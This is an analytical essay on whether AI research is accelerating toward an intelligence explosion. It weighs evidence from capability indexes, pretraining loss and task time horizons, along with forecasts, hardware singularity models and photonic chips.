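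Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. People disagree most about bottlenecks, but the analysis of them is among the redacted parts.

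Mowshowitz says that with only the released models, one could argue for a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate. The unredacted data also include models that Anthropic kept for internal use, and adding these makes the change look much more like a steeper slope.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. If labour makes up a third of research effort, researchers would have to be getting about five times as much done to speed up progress that much. The median answer in Anthropic's March poll was four times, for an earlier model, and the company considered even that too high. METR's guess is therefore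 possible, but only if researchers' output rose a lot between March and October, or if labour makes up more than a third of research effort.

A good rival explanation is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), responding to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, pointed out that OpenAI's models had gone through a similar change in 2024. Their scores began to rise about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody attributes that change to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The slope for Anthropic's models changed only once, in late 2025, by about the same amount, and growth was roughly steady afterward.

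Epoch AI has evidence that fits this explanation. On three of its four measures, progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on those conditions.

METR's comparison with other companies is also consistent with Anthropic catching up to them. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its speedup was not available to the field as a whole.

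Reasoning training and AI help with research would bend the graph in much the same way at first. Over time, reasoning training should raise the slope only once, while a feedback loop from AI help should keep raising it. About a year of data since the bend isn't enough to tell the two apart, at least for readers who can't see the redacted parts.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

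*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) calculates a model's loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging the results. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and another 25%, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

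In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since 2022. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a good predictor, and that the other methods mainly put it to use.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the loss of 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own codebase. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies add compute and data, would have predicted a slowdown.

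AI helping with the research is one possible cause of the sevenfold increase, but the increase is partly so large because little happened before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training done after pretraining. Any company that neglected pretraining, or struggled with it, and then fixed the problem would show a sharp break in its trend.

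In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the line bends because OpenAI succeeded in scaling up pretraining after failing to do so for about two years. The resulting model, code-named Spud, appeared in about March 2026, where the bend begins. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would then have had a stock of unused computing power to spend on larger runs over the next five or six months. gw considers this the default explanation, not a certainty, and I see no published evidence for a better one.

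Better training data could also have helped. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI's test consists of code, so more or better code in the training data might lower the loss more than it raises general ability. Some of the gain from better data could itself come from AI, which can help prepare data, but people were improving data long before AI could help.

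OpenAI concedes that the test set is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the graph would understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

Even a real fall in loss is an imprecise guide to gains in capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in reply to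 Pachocki.

The reverse has happened in 2026, with OpenAI's loss breaking its trend while two broad indexes of capability have stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. For now, the sevenfold figure is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, but it gives little reason to think that its AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

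### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, is easier to picture. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. The figures here come from Understanding AI and Anthropic:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
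| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The time horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. These are too few models to establish an exact rate, but METR's full data show a similar change, from doubling every seven months to every four. As with the capability index, reasoning models could account for much of the speedup.

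A time horizon of 12 hours means that a model has an even chance of completing a self-contained task that takes a person 12 hours. People often misread it to mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, or that it can do whatever an employee does in a day and a half. METR can't measure longer time horizons once it runs out of hard tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower limit.

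*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new material, which includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Growth on the checkable tasks was still exponential. But the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Designing useful tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so this failure matters more than its small place in the results might suggest.

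Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be usable. In March 2026 METR examined code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench, the set of software problems on which the Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself. All the changes had passed the automatic tests, but according to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A company that relied on such scores would overestimate how much work its agents could take over, though more human feedback might have made some of the rejected changes acceptable.

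### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind has reported the clearest evidence against a general speedup. In October 2026, the company found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

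AI writes most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, yet only Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress. Each company also chose its own index, and the two indexes differ, so some of the contrast may come from how progress was measured.

A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November. He was using the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors. In that sense, his statement and the earlier one can both be true, though they seem to conflict. AI could be a major factor in every new model while the trend stayed straight, if it supplied the extra effort that a laboratory needs each year as ideas get harder to find. The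 trend may also have changed since October, but an interview is much weaker evidence of that than new measurements would be.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers took the possibility seriously before most of these figures existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

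Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path in which AI gets very good at programming, then takes over parts of research projects, and eventually runs whole projects. They disagreed about what would come next. Researchers at the leading companies found explosive growth more believable than the academics did, perhaps because they had seen better models, or because people who expect such growth are more likely to take those jobs.

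Twenty out of 25 may not reflect a consensus, because Field and colleagues had invited 182 people. They found some of them by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and others through recommendations and an AI safety training programme. People who think the subject is silly probably didn't reply. The interviews are good evidence of how researchers reason about an explosion and where they disagree, but not of how many believe in one.

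Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half thought companies would keep them for internal use, and only four expected a public release. The most common reason for withholding them was competitive advantage, followed by a shortage of compute. If that half is right, public models will become a worse guide to the pace of progress inside companies, as Anthropic's unreleased models already suggest.

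Altman's remark in July 2026 about being in the singularity went well beyond what anyone had measured. That month, Cunningham and colleagues still estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster research was below the threshold, and in August Anthropic estimated its own speedup at less than double. Clark had more evidence when he said much the same in October. Both men may be right in the loose sense of "singularity", but the data don't come close to showing one in the mathematical sense.

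The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more precise claim on November 10, five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

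They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity gains | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each capability point helps research | July or December 2027 |
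| Run their full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company. Those data include staff estimates that METR distrusts and Claude's ratings of its own work. METR's assessment, including its guess that AI caused 80% of the speedup, influenced the forecast most. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speedup of about 1.2.

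Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model's forecasts had been too slow. They may be right, but the measurement was rough, and such a large disagreement with the model is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, predicted that AI would be doing 99% of AI research in about 2032.

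## Whether a jump in hardware would make an explosion more likely

Advances in AI have usually come with better and more plentiful chips, so a sudden jump in hardware, such as a chip that did ten times as much work for the same price, could plausibly make an intelligence explosion more likely. Some of the earliest mathematical models of an explosion were about hardware, and they seem to support this idea.

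### Researchers that run on the chips they improve

In Yudkowsky's 1996 example, computers double in speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, becoming infinitely fast after a total of four years. Ord uses the same series to explain an older model from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that artificial computer scientists would help improve the computers they ran on.

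His own version includes human scientists and a budget:

**dc/dt = R × x**

**d(ln x)/dt = A × c**

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* is how much computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when AI has reached roughly human ability in science. *R* is the yearly spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, the same budget adds more researchers as computers get cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, which was his estimate of the pace in 1985.

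With any spending at all, the community becomes infinite in a finite time. If *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research ability as the whole human community has, this takes about four and a half years. It takes about 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and about 21 and a half if *R* is 0.01. Most of the growth comes at the end. When *R* is 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and about ten to grow tenfold, but only about one more to reach 100 times its original size.

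Solomonoff guessed that by 2025, ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the equations would reach infinity in about 2036. He took this to mean that they would break down, but still thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold. He compared the effect to getting relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in one year.

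In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how optimistic the assumptions behind a singularity had to be. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge makes computers faster by the same percentage. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially, which is a version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computers do the research instead, and faster computers do it faster, their speed in this model becomes infinite by a particular date.

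Moravec thought this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. He found that if computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, the result is ordinary exponential growth. But if it grows with the square of knowledge, perhaps because knowledge makes computers both faster and more numerous, there is still a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he showed that any power above 1 is enough. Growth reaches infinity after one unit of time with a power of 2, after ten units with a power of 1.1, and after 100 with a power of 1.01. A singularity that far away doesn't mean much, because something else would probably stop the growth first.

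Computers don't have to double in speed with each generation. Suppose that the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and the fourth 16 times. If the first generation takes two years to develop, the second takes six months and the third less than three months, and infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who found it hard to justify any power above 1. He argued that the internet's value to each user grows more like the logarithm of the number of users, so doubling the users doesn't double that value. The resulting equation, which Ord uses as his main example, never reaches infinity.

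### More researchers, more experiments and the hardware overhang

Hardware can matter even if AI doesn't design the chips. Better chips let a company run more AI researchers and give those researchers more computing power for experiments, while more efficient software mostly just adds researchers.

A jump in hardware could make a big difference. If labour and compute are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers only doubles research effort. If compute also increases tenfold, research effort rises almost twentyfold.

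Another argument is based on *hardware overhang*, which means having more computing power than the best existing software can use well. Vinge thought an overhang might arise because he expected the software for a self-aware machine to take a lot of trial and error. By the time it worked, computers would probably be substantially more powerful than a brain.

Suppose a new program can do a scientist's job and needs 1,000 chips to run. If only 1,000 suitable chips exist, only one copy can run until factories make more, but if a million already exist, 1,000 copies can run on the first day. An overhang therefore makes a takeoff faster by removing the wait for hardware, and a jump in hardware that came before the right software would make the overhang larger.

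There is no sign of a large stock of idle AI chips today. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for AI agents. But an overhang doesn't require idle chips, because a company could move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, giving up the revenue. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's machines could do the work of millions of expert researchers if AI were good enough, which would be an overhang of this kind. The argument is convincing that a takeoff could begin quickly, but it doesn't show that the takeoff would continue.

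### What a tenfold jump is worth

Computing power is already growing so fast that a tenfold jump would be less dramatic than it sounds. Epoch AI's estimates cover several kinds of growth:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
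| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times | 1.5 years |
| Compute used to train leading language models | about 5 times | 1.4 years |

The figures for chip sales and agents come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, updated in October and November 2026. Chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. The figure for training is an average since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

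If a better chip suddenly multiplied new computing capacity by ten, the world would be about two and a half years ahead of the capacity it could otherwise expect. For running AI agents, the gain would be about a year and a half.

The first row of the table has a larger figure because much of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending. A tenfold gain in performance per dollar would bring forward almost six years of progress in the chips themselves. It would therefore matter most if companies could no longer increase their budgets.

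Chips already improve in jumps. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much work per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. That gain didn't cause an intelligence explosion, but AI couldn't do much research for most of those years, so we can't infer from it what a similar gain would do now.

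In Solomonoff's growth model, a chip that is ten times as good has the same effect as a budget ten times as large. If *R* is 0.1, a tenfold jump at the start means the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years instead of 11. It would reach infinity without the jump too, so in this model the jump makes an explosion earlier but not more likely.

The same is mostly true of the standard model. Suppose that AI does all the research and a company suddenly has ten times as much compute. If λ is 0.8, progress becomes about 6.3 times as fast. The value of *r* doesn't change, so what happens next depends on which side of 1 it was already on:

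- **If *r* is 1.39,** progress was going to accelerate anyway. Without the jump, it takes about 28 months for the pace to increase tenfold. After the jump, the same amount of software progress takes less than five months, unless training time prevents it.
- **If *r* is 0.79,** progress was going to slow down, and it still does. The first doubling of software quality takes about three weeks instead of four and a half months, but each doubling still takes 16% longer than the one before. After about two years, progress is back to its original pace.

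In the second case, the software would still double in quality more than 12 times in two years, compared with about four without the jump. People outside the company might find it hard to tell this burst from an explosion while it was happening, and it could cause many of the same dangers. The burst would end because an explosion needs a series of gains and the jump supplies only one.

A single jump could still make an explosion more likely in two ways. A company could use the extra compute to train a more capable model that takes over research tasks people still have to do, which could push the feedback loop over the threshold. The jump could also allow research to be automated earlier, while more easy software improvements are left to find. Both are plausible only if the loop is already close to the threshold.

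### How long it takes to make a chip

Solomonoff's model has no minimum time for developing a computer. In reality, engineers have to design a new chip, factories have to make it, and someone has to build a data center with enough electricity to run it. AI might speed up all of these steps, but Ord's theorem rules out a singularity if there is any minimum time for a round of improvement.

A simple way to see the effect is to rerun the series of two years, one year, six months and so on, with a rule that no doubling can take less than six months. The table gives the speed of computers after each number of years, compared with their speed at the start:

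| Years | Every doubling takes two years | Minimum of one year | Minimum of six months | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | infinite |
| 5 | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | – |
| 10 | 32 times | 512 times | 65,536 times | – |

With a six-month minimum, the series becomes two years, one year, six months, six months and so on. After the first three years, this is ordinary exponential growth of fourfold a year. Performance per dollar has been growing by only 49% a year, and over ten years the difference between the two rates becomes very large. The minimum therefore prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but still allows very fast change.

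Six months is probably too optimistic for now. Performance per dollar has been doubling every 1.7 years, and Epoch AI counts chips when companies sell them, which may be some time before the chips are in use. In 2025, a company with a much better processor design would also have had to wait for advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and for high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, these were the main limits on making AI chips that year, not the processors themselves.

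On the other hand, construction can go faster than people expect. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But builders did this by spending far more money and buying more of the chips that factories could already make. A new way of making chips would take longer. Solomonoff thought that the falling cost of computing depended on new technologies, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but he admitted that for undiscovered technologies, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

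### Faster isn't the same as more intelligent

In a 2012 article responding to Chalmers, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguished between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, minds run faster and faster but don't become better at thinking. If a simulated society sped up together, its members would notice no change in themselves, but the outside world would seem to slow down.

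Solomonoff's and Moravec's models mostly describe speed explosions, because in them faster computers lead to more research but the machines don't think any better. A speed explosion could still matter a lot to everyone else. A society that thought a thousand times as fast would do a century of thinking in about five weeks, although it would still have to wait for experiments.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar objection in 2008, when he dismissed the idea that sheer processing power is pixie dust that magically solves problems. He was right that a faster computer doesn't become intelligent on its own. But companies now have training methods that reliably turn more computing power into more capable models. A hardware jump today would therefore produce better AI, not just speed up existing programs as it would have in 2008.

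Thorstad makes a stronger version of the objection, that capability rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves.

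Language models have mostly followed the same pattern. According to Cunningham and colleagues, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If increasing compute helps as much as increasing efficiency by the same factor, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 15 points. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the best models have gained about 15.5 points a year since early 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. A tenfold jump in training compute would therefore raise scores by about as much as a year of recent progress.

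A year of progress is still substantial, and progress that looks small on one measure can look large on another. Thorstad asked supporters of an explosion to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had provided a plausible one. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete, is now a good candidate. It grew about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2026. It doesn't measure intelligence, but it is clearly related to how useful AI is in research.

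The chance of an explosion depends on how much those 15 points would speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 9% per point, which may be too high. Compounded over 15 points, that would make research about 3.6 times as productive. So Thorstad is right that a jump in computing power would produce a much smaller improvement in research, but that improvement could still be large.

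### What Moore's law shows about chip research

Thorstad's other evidence against an explosion is that chipmakers needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up the pace of Moore's law, according to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues.

But the same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. In 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of the technology, so *r* was about 5. If the researchers had been AIs running on those chips, their numbers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

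Davidson and colleagues start from a similar figure in their 2025 note for Forethought. They estimate that human thinking accounts for about 60% of the effort put into chip research, which lowers *r* to about 3. They then double it, because better chips also let a company train more capable AI, and lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. Many experts think chips are approaching physical limits, so they reduce *r* further, without giving a number. They conclude only that *r* is comfortably above 1.

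The note compares three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each could keep accelerating without the others, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation:

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | about 50% |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | about 65% |
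| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building the factories | about 80% |

Production scores highest because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, even without new ideas. Davidson and colleagues add up the *r* values of loops that work together. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three.

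These odds are educated guesses that rely on rough adjustments. Past values of *r* may also be a poor guide to future ones. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that circuits overheat if they draw too much power, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. Still, his figure of 18 is weak evidence against a hardware explosion.

An explosion could be slow even if *r* is high, because *r* doesn't measure how long the first doubling takes. The hardware loops may be more likely than the software loop to accelerate and still be much slower to start, because new chips and factories take much longer to bring into use than new software.

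### Can linked loops explode?

The most developed reply to the sceptics is that software and hardware don't have to explode separately. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI does some of the work in software research, chip research and the production of ordinary goods and services.

The model has two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, better software and chips add to the supply of AI labour, which helps improve them further. In the economic kind, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips, which run more AI workers. Growth explodes if the two together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

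Sandberg describes an earlier growth model with two feedback loops, capital and past inventions, which together cause explosive growth even when neither could alone.

In the new model, three things determine whether growth explodes: how much of the economy's income goes to workers, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how many tasks AI has taken over in each sector. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain the results in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*:

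- If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, explosive growth begins at 13%.
- At 8%, the long-run growth rate doubles, but growth doesn't explode.
- Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods.
- If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, a simple simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

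The figure for chip research comes from the history of Moore's law, which shows that chip technology has improved a lot for each increase in research effort. Extra AI labour therefore produces more progress there than it would elsewhere.

The 13% threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends on the generous assumption that tasks are on the borderline between substitutes and complements, so the tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter, and they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. But the six-year simulation leaves the bottlenecks out.

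Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work that people did in 1800, and growth hasn't exploded, which is another reason for caution. This doesn't completely refute the model, because tractors and looms automated almost no research and people moved on to new kinds of work. But it suggests that the remaining human tasks matter more than they do in the simple version of the model. Even in the model, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

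In the model, three things determine whether growth explodes, and the current speed of chips is not one of them. A chip ten times as good would give the economy more AI labour, and by making AI cheaper it might lead companies to automate more tasks. But an explosion depends more on whether AI can take over the research that produces each new generation of chips.

### Where extra hardware would matter most

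The objections to software and hardware explosions are hard to hold at the same time. Someone who thinks a software explosion will stall because experiments need too much compute can't also dismiss a big jump in compute as unimportant. But if they expect better software to be enough, they have little reason to think an explosion depends on a hardware breakthrough.

Suppose first that compute is the bottleneck, and that extra AI researchers can at most double research effort on the existing chips. A tenfold jump in compute raises that limit from two times the original effort to 20 times. Better hardware helps most in this case. But once the company has enough AI researchers to reach the new limit, research effort can grow further only with more chips, so any explosion would then go only as fast as factories can make them.

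If labour and compute are good substitutes and *r* is above 1, software can take off on the chips companies already have. A jump in hardware then barely changes the chance of an explosion, but it can still make the takeoff faster and leave people less time to react. For safety, this lost time could matter as much as a change in the probability of an explosion.

If the software loop is just below the threshold for an explosion, hardware could determine whether one happens. Under Davidson and colleagues' rule of adding up the values of *r*, even a modest contribution from chip research would be enough to cross the threshold. But AI would have to keep improving chips, because a single better chip adds nothing to *r*.

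A way for people or robots to build chip factories much faster might do more to cause an intelligence explosion than a much faster chip would, because it would shorten every later round of hardware improvement. A new kind of chip, such as one that computes with light, would have a similar effect only if its makers could keep improving it and get each new version into data centers quickly.

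## Whether a photonic computing breakthrough would change the picture

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights and adding up the results. Photonic chips do this with light instead of electric current. Research teams have presented some of these chips as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. A photonic chip that made AI computing a hundred times cheaper would be a very large jump in hardware, but a single jump can't sustain an intelligence explosion.

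### How light multiplies

Light is a wave, and a device called a modulator can set its amplitude (the height of the wave) to represent a number. When two beams from the same laser meet, they interfere. Their amplitudes add if their peaks line up, and subtract if the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other.

Suppose a chip has to multiply the inputs 0.8 and 0.4 by a matrix with the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, −0.25). The correct results are 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A simple photonic circuit could find them like this:

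| Step | Form of the signal | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Converters turn the digital inputs into voltages | Electronic | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Modulators set the amplitudes of two laser beams | Electronic to optical | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Each beam passes through a part that weakens it by a set amount | Optical | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |
| The beams meet in a combiner with two exits, adding at one and subtracting at the other | Optical | 0.5 ÷ √2 and 0.3 ÷ √2 |
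| Detectors measure the brightness at each exit, which is the square of the amplitude | Optical to electronic | 0.125 and 0.045 |
| Converters make these digital, and a computer doubles them and takes the square roots | Electronic | 0.5 and 0.3 |

(The √2 appears because the combiner shares the light between two exits. A detector also can't tell 0.3 from −0.3, so a real device needs a reference beam or some other way to recover the sign.)

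Larger matrices need a mesh of many such combiners. *Quantifying power use in silicon photonic neural networks* (Tait, 2021) compares this design with one that gives each input its own colour of light. In the second design, tiny silicon rings let through a set share of each colour, and a detector adds up the brightness of all the colours at once.

Converting between electricity and light takes a lot of energy, but photonic chips are appealing for large matrices because the conversion energy per multiplication falls as the matrix grows. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million multiplications. If the weights stay in place, the chip converts only the 1,000 inputs and 1,000 results, so it does 500 multiplications per conversion.

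### Two announcements and what the researchers tested

In April 2024 a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing described a photonic chip called Taichi in the journal *Science*. The university announced the chip in *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024). TOPS/W means trillions of operations a second per watt. Live Science's *China develops new light-based chiplet that could power artificial general intelligence* quotes the researchers as expecting Taichi to support "a new era of AGI".

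The tests were much more modest. Taichi sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 categories with 91.89% accuracy and photographs into 100 categories with 87.74% accuracy. It also generated music in the style of Bach and pictures in the style of an artist. This was an advance for photonic chips, which had mostly handled tasks like telling apart ten digits or four vowel sounds. But electronic chips had done such tasks for years, and the tasks have little to do with AI research.

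Taichi's size is also easy to misread. *Large-scale distributed diffractive-interference hybrid photonic chiplets* (Chen and Shen, 2024) reports a network of 13.96 million artificial neurons, but the team reached that number by dividing a task among many small units. Each unit apparently has 4,256 neurons, of which only 3.8%, or about 160, are adjustable. Fixed neurons save energy but can't learn anything new, which is a serious drawback in hardware for training AI. Chen and Shen are still enthusiastic about Taichi, but they aren't neutral, since Chen works at Tsinghua and Shen runs Lightelligence, a photonic chip company.

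The other announcement came from Aalto University in Finland in November 2025. Titled *AI at the speed of light just became a possibility*, it calls the work "a remarkable step towards next-generation Artificial General Intelligence hardware". Live Science went further with the headline *Scientists say they've eliminated a major AI bottleneck*.

The method itself is clever. Most optical devices need several passes of light to multiply one matrix by another, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct tensor processing with coherent light*, do it in one:

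1. A screen encodes the first matrix as a pattern of brightness in a laser beam.
2. Another screen tilts the light from each row by a different amount.
3. Lenses spread all the rows over the same area, where a third screen multiplies them by the second matrix.
4. More lenses add up the products. Because each row has its own tilt, its results land in a different place on a camera.

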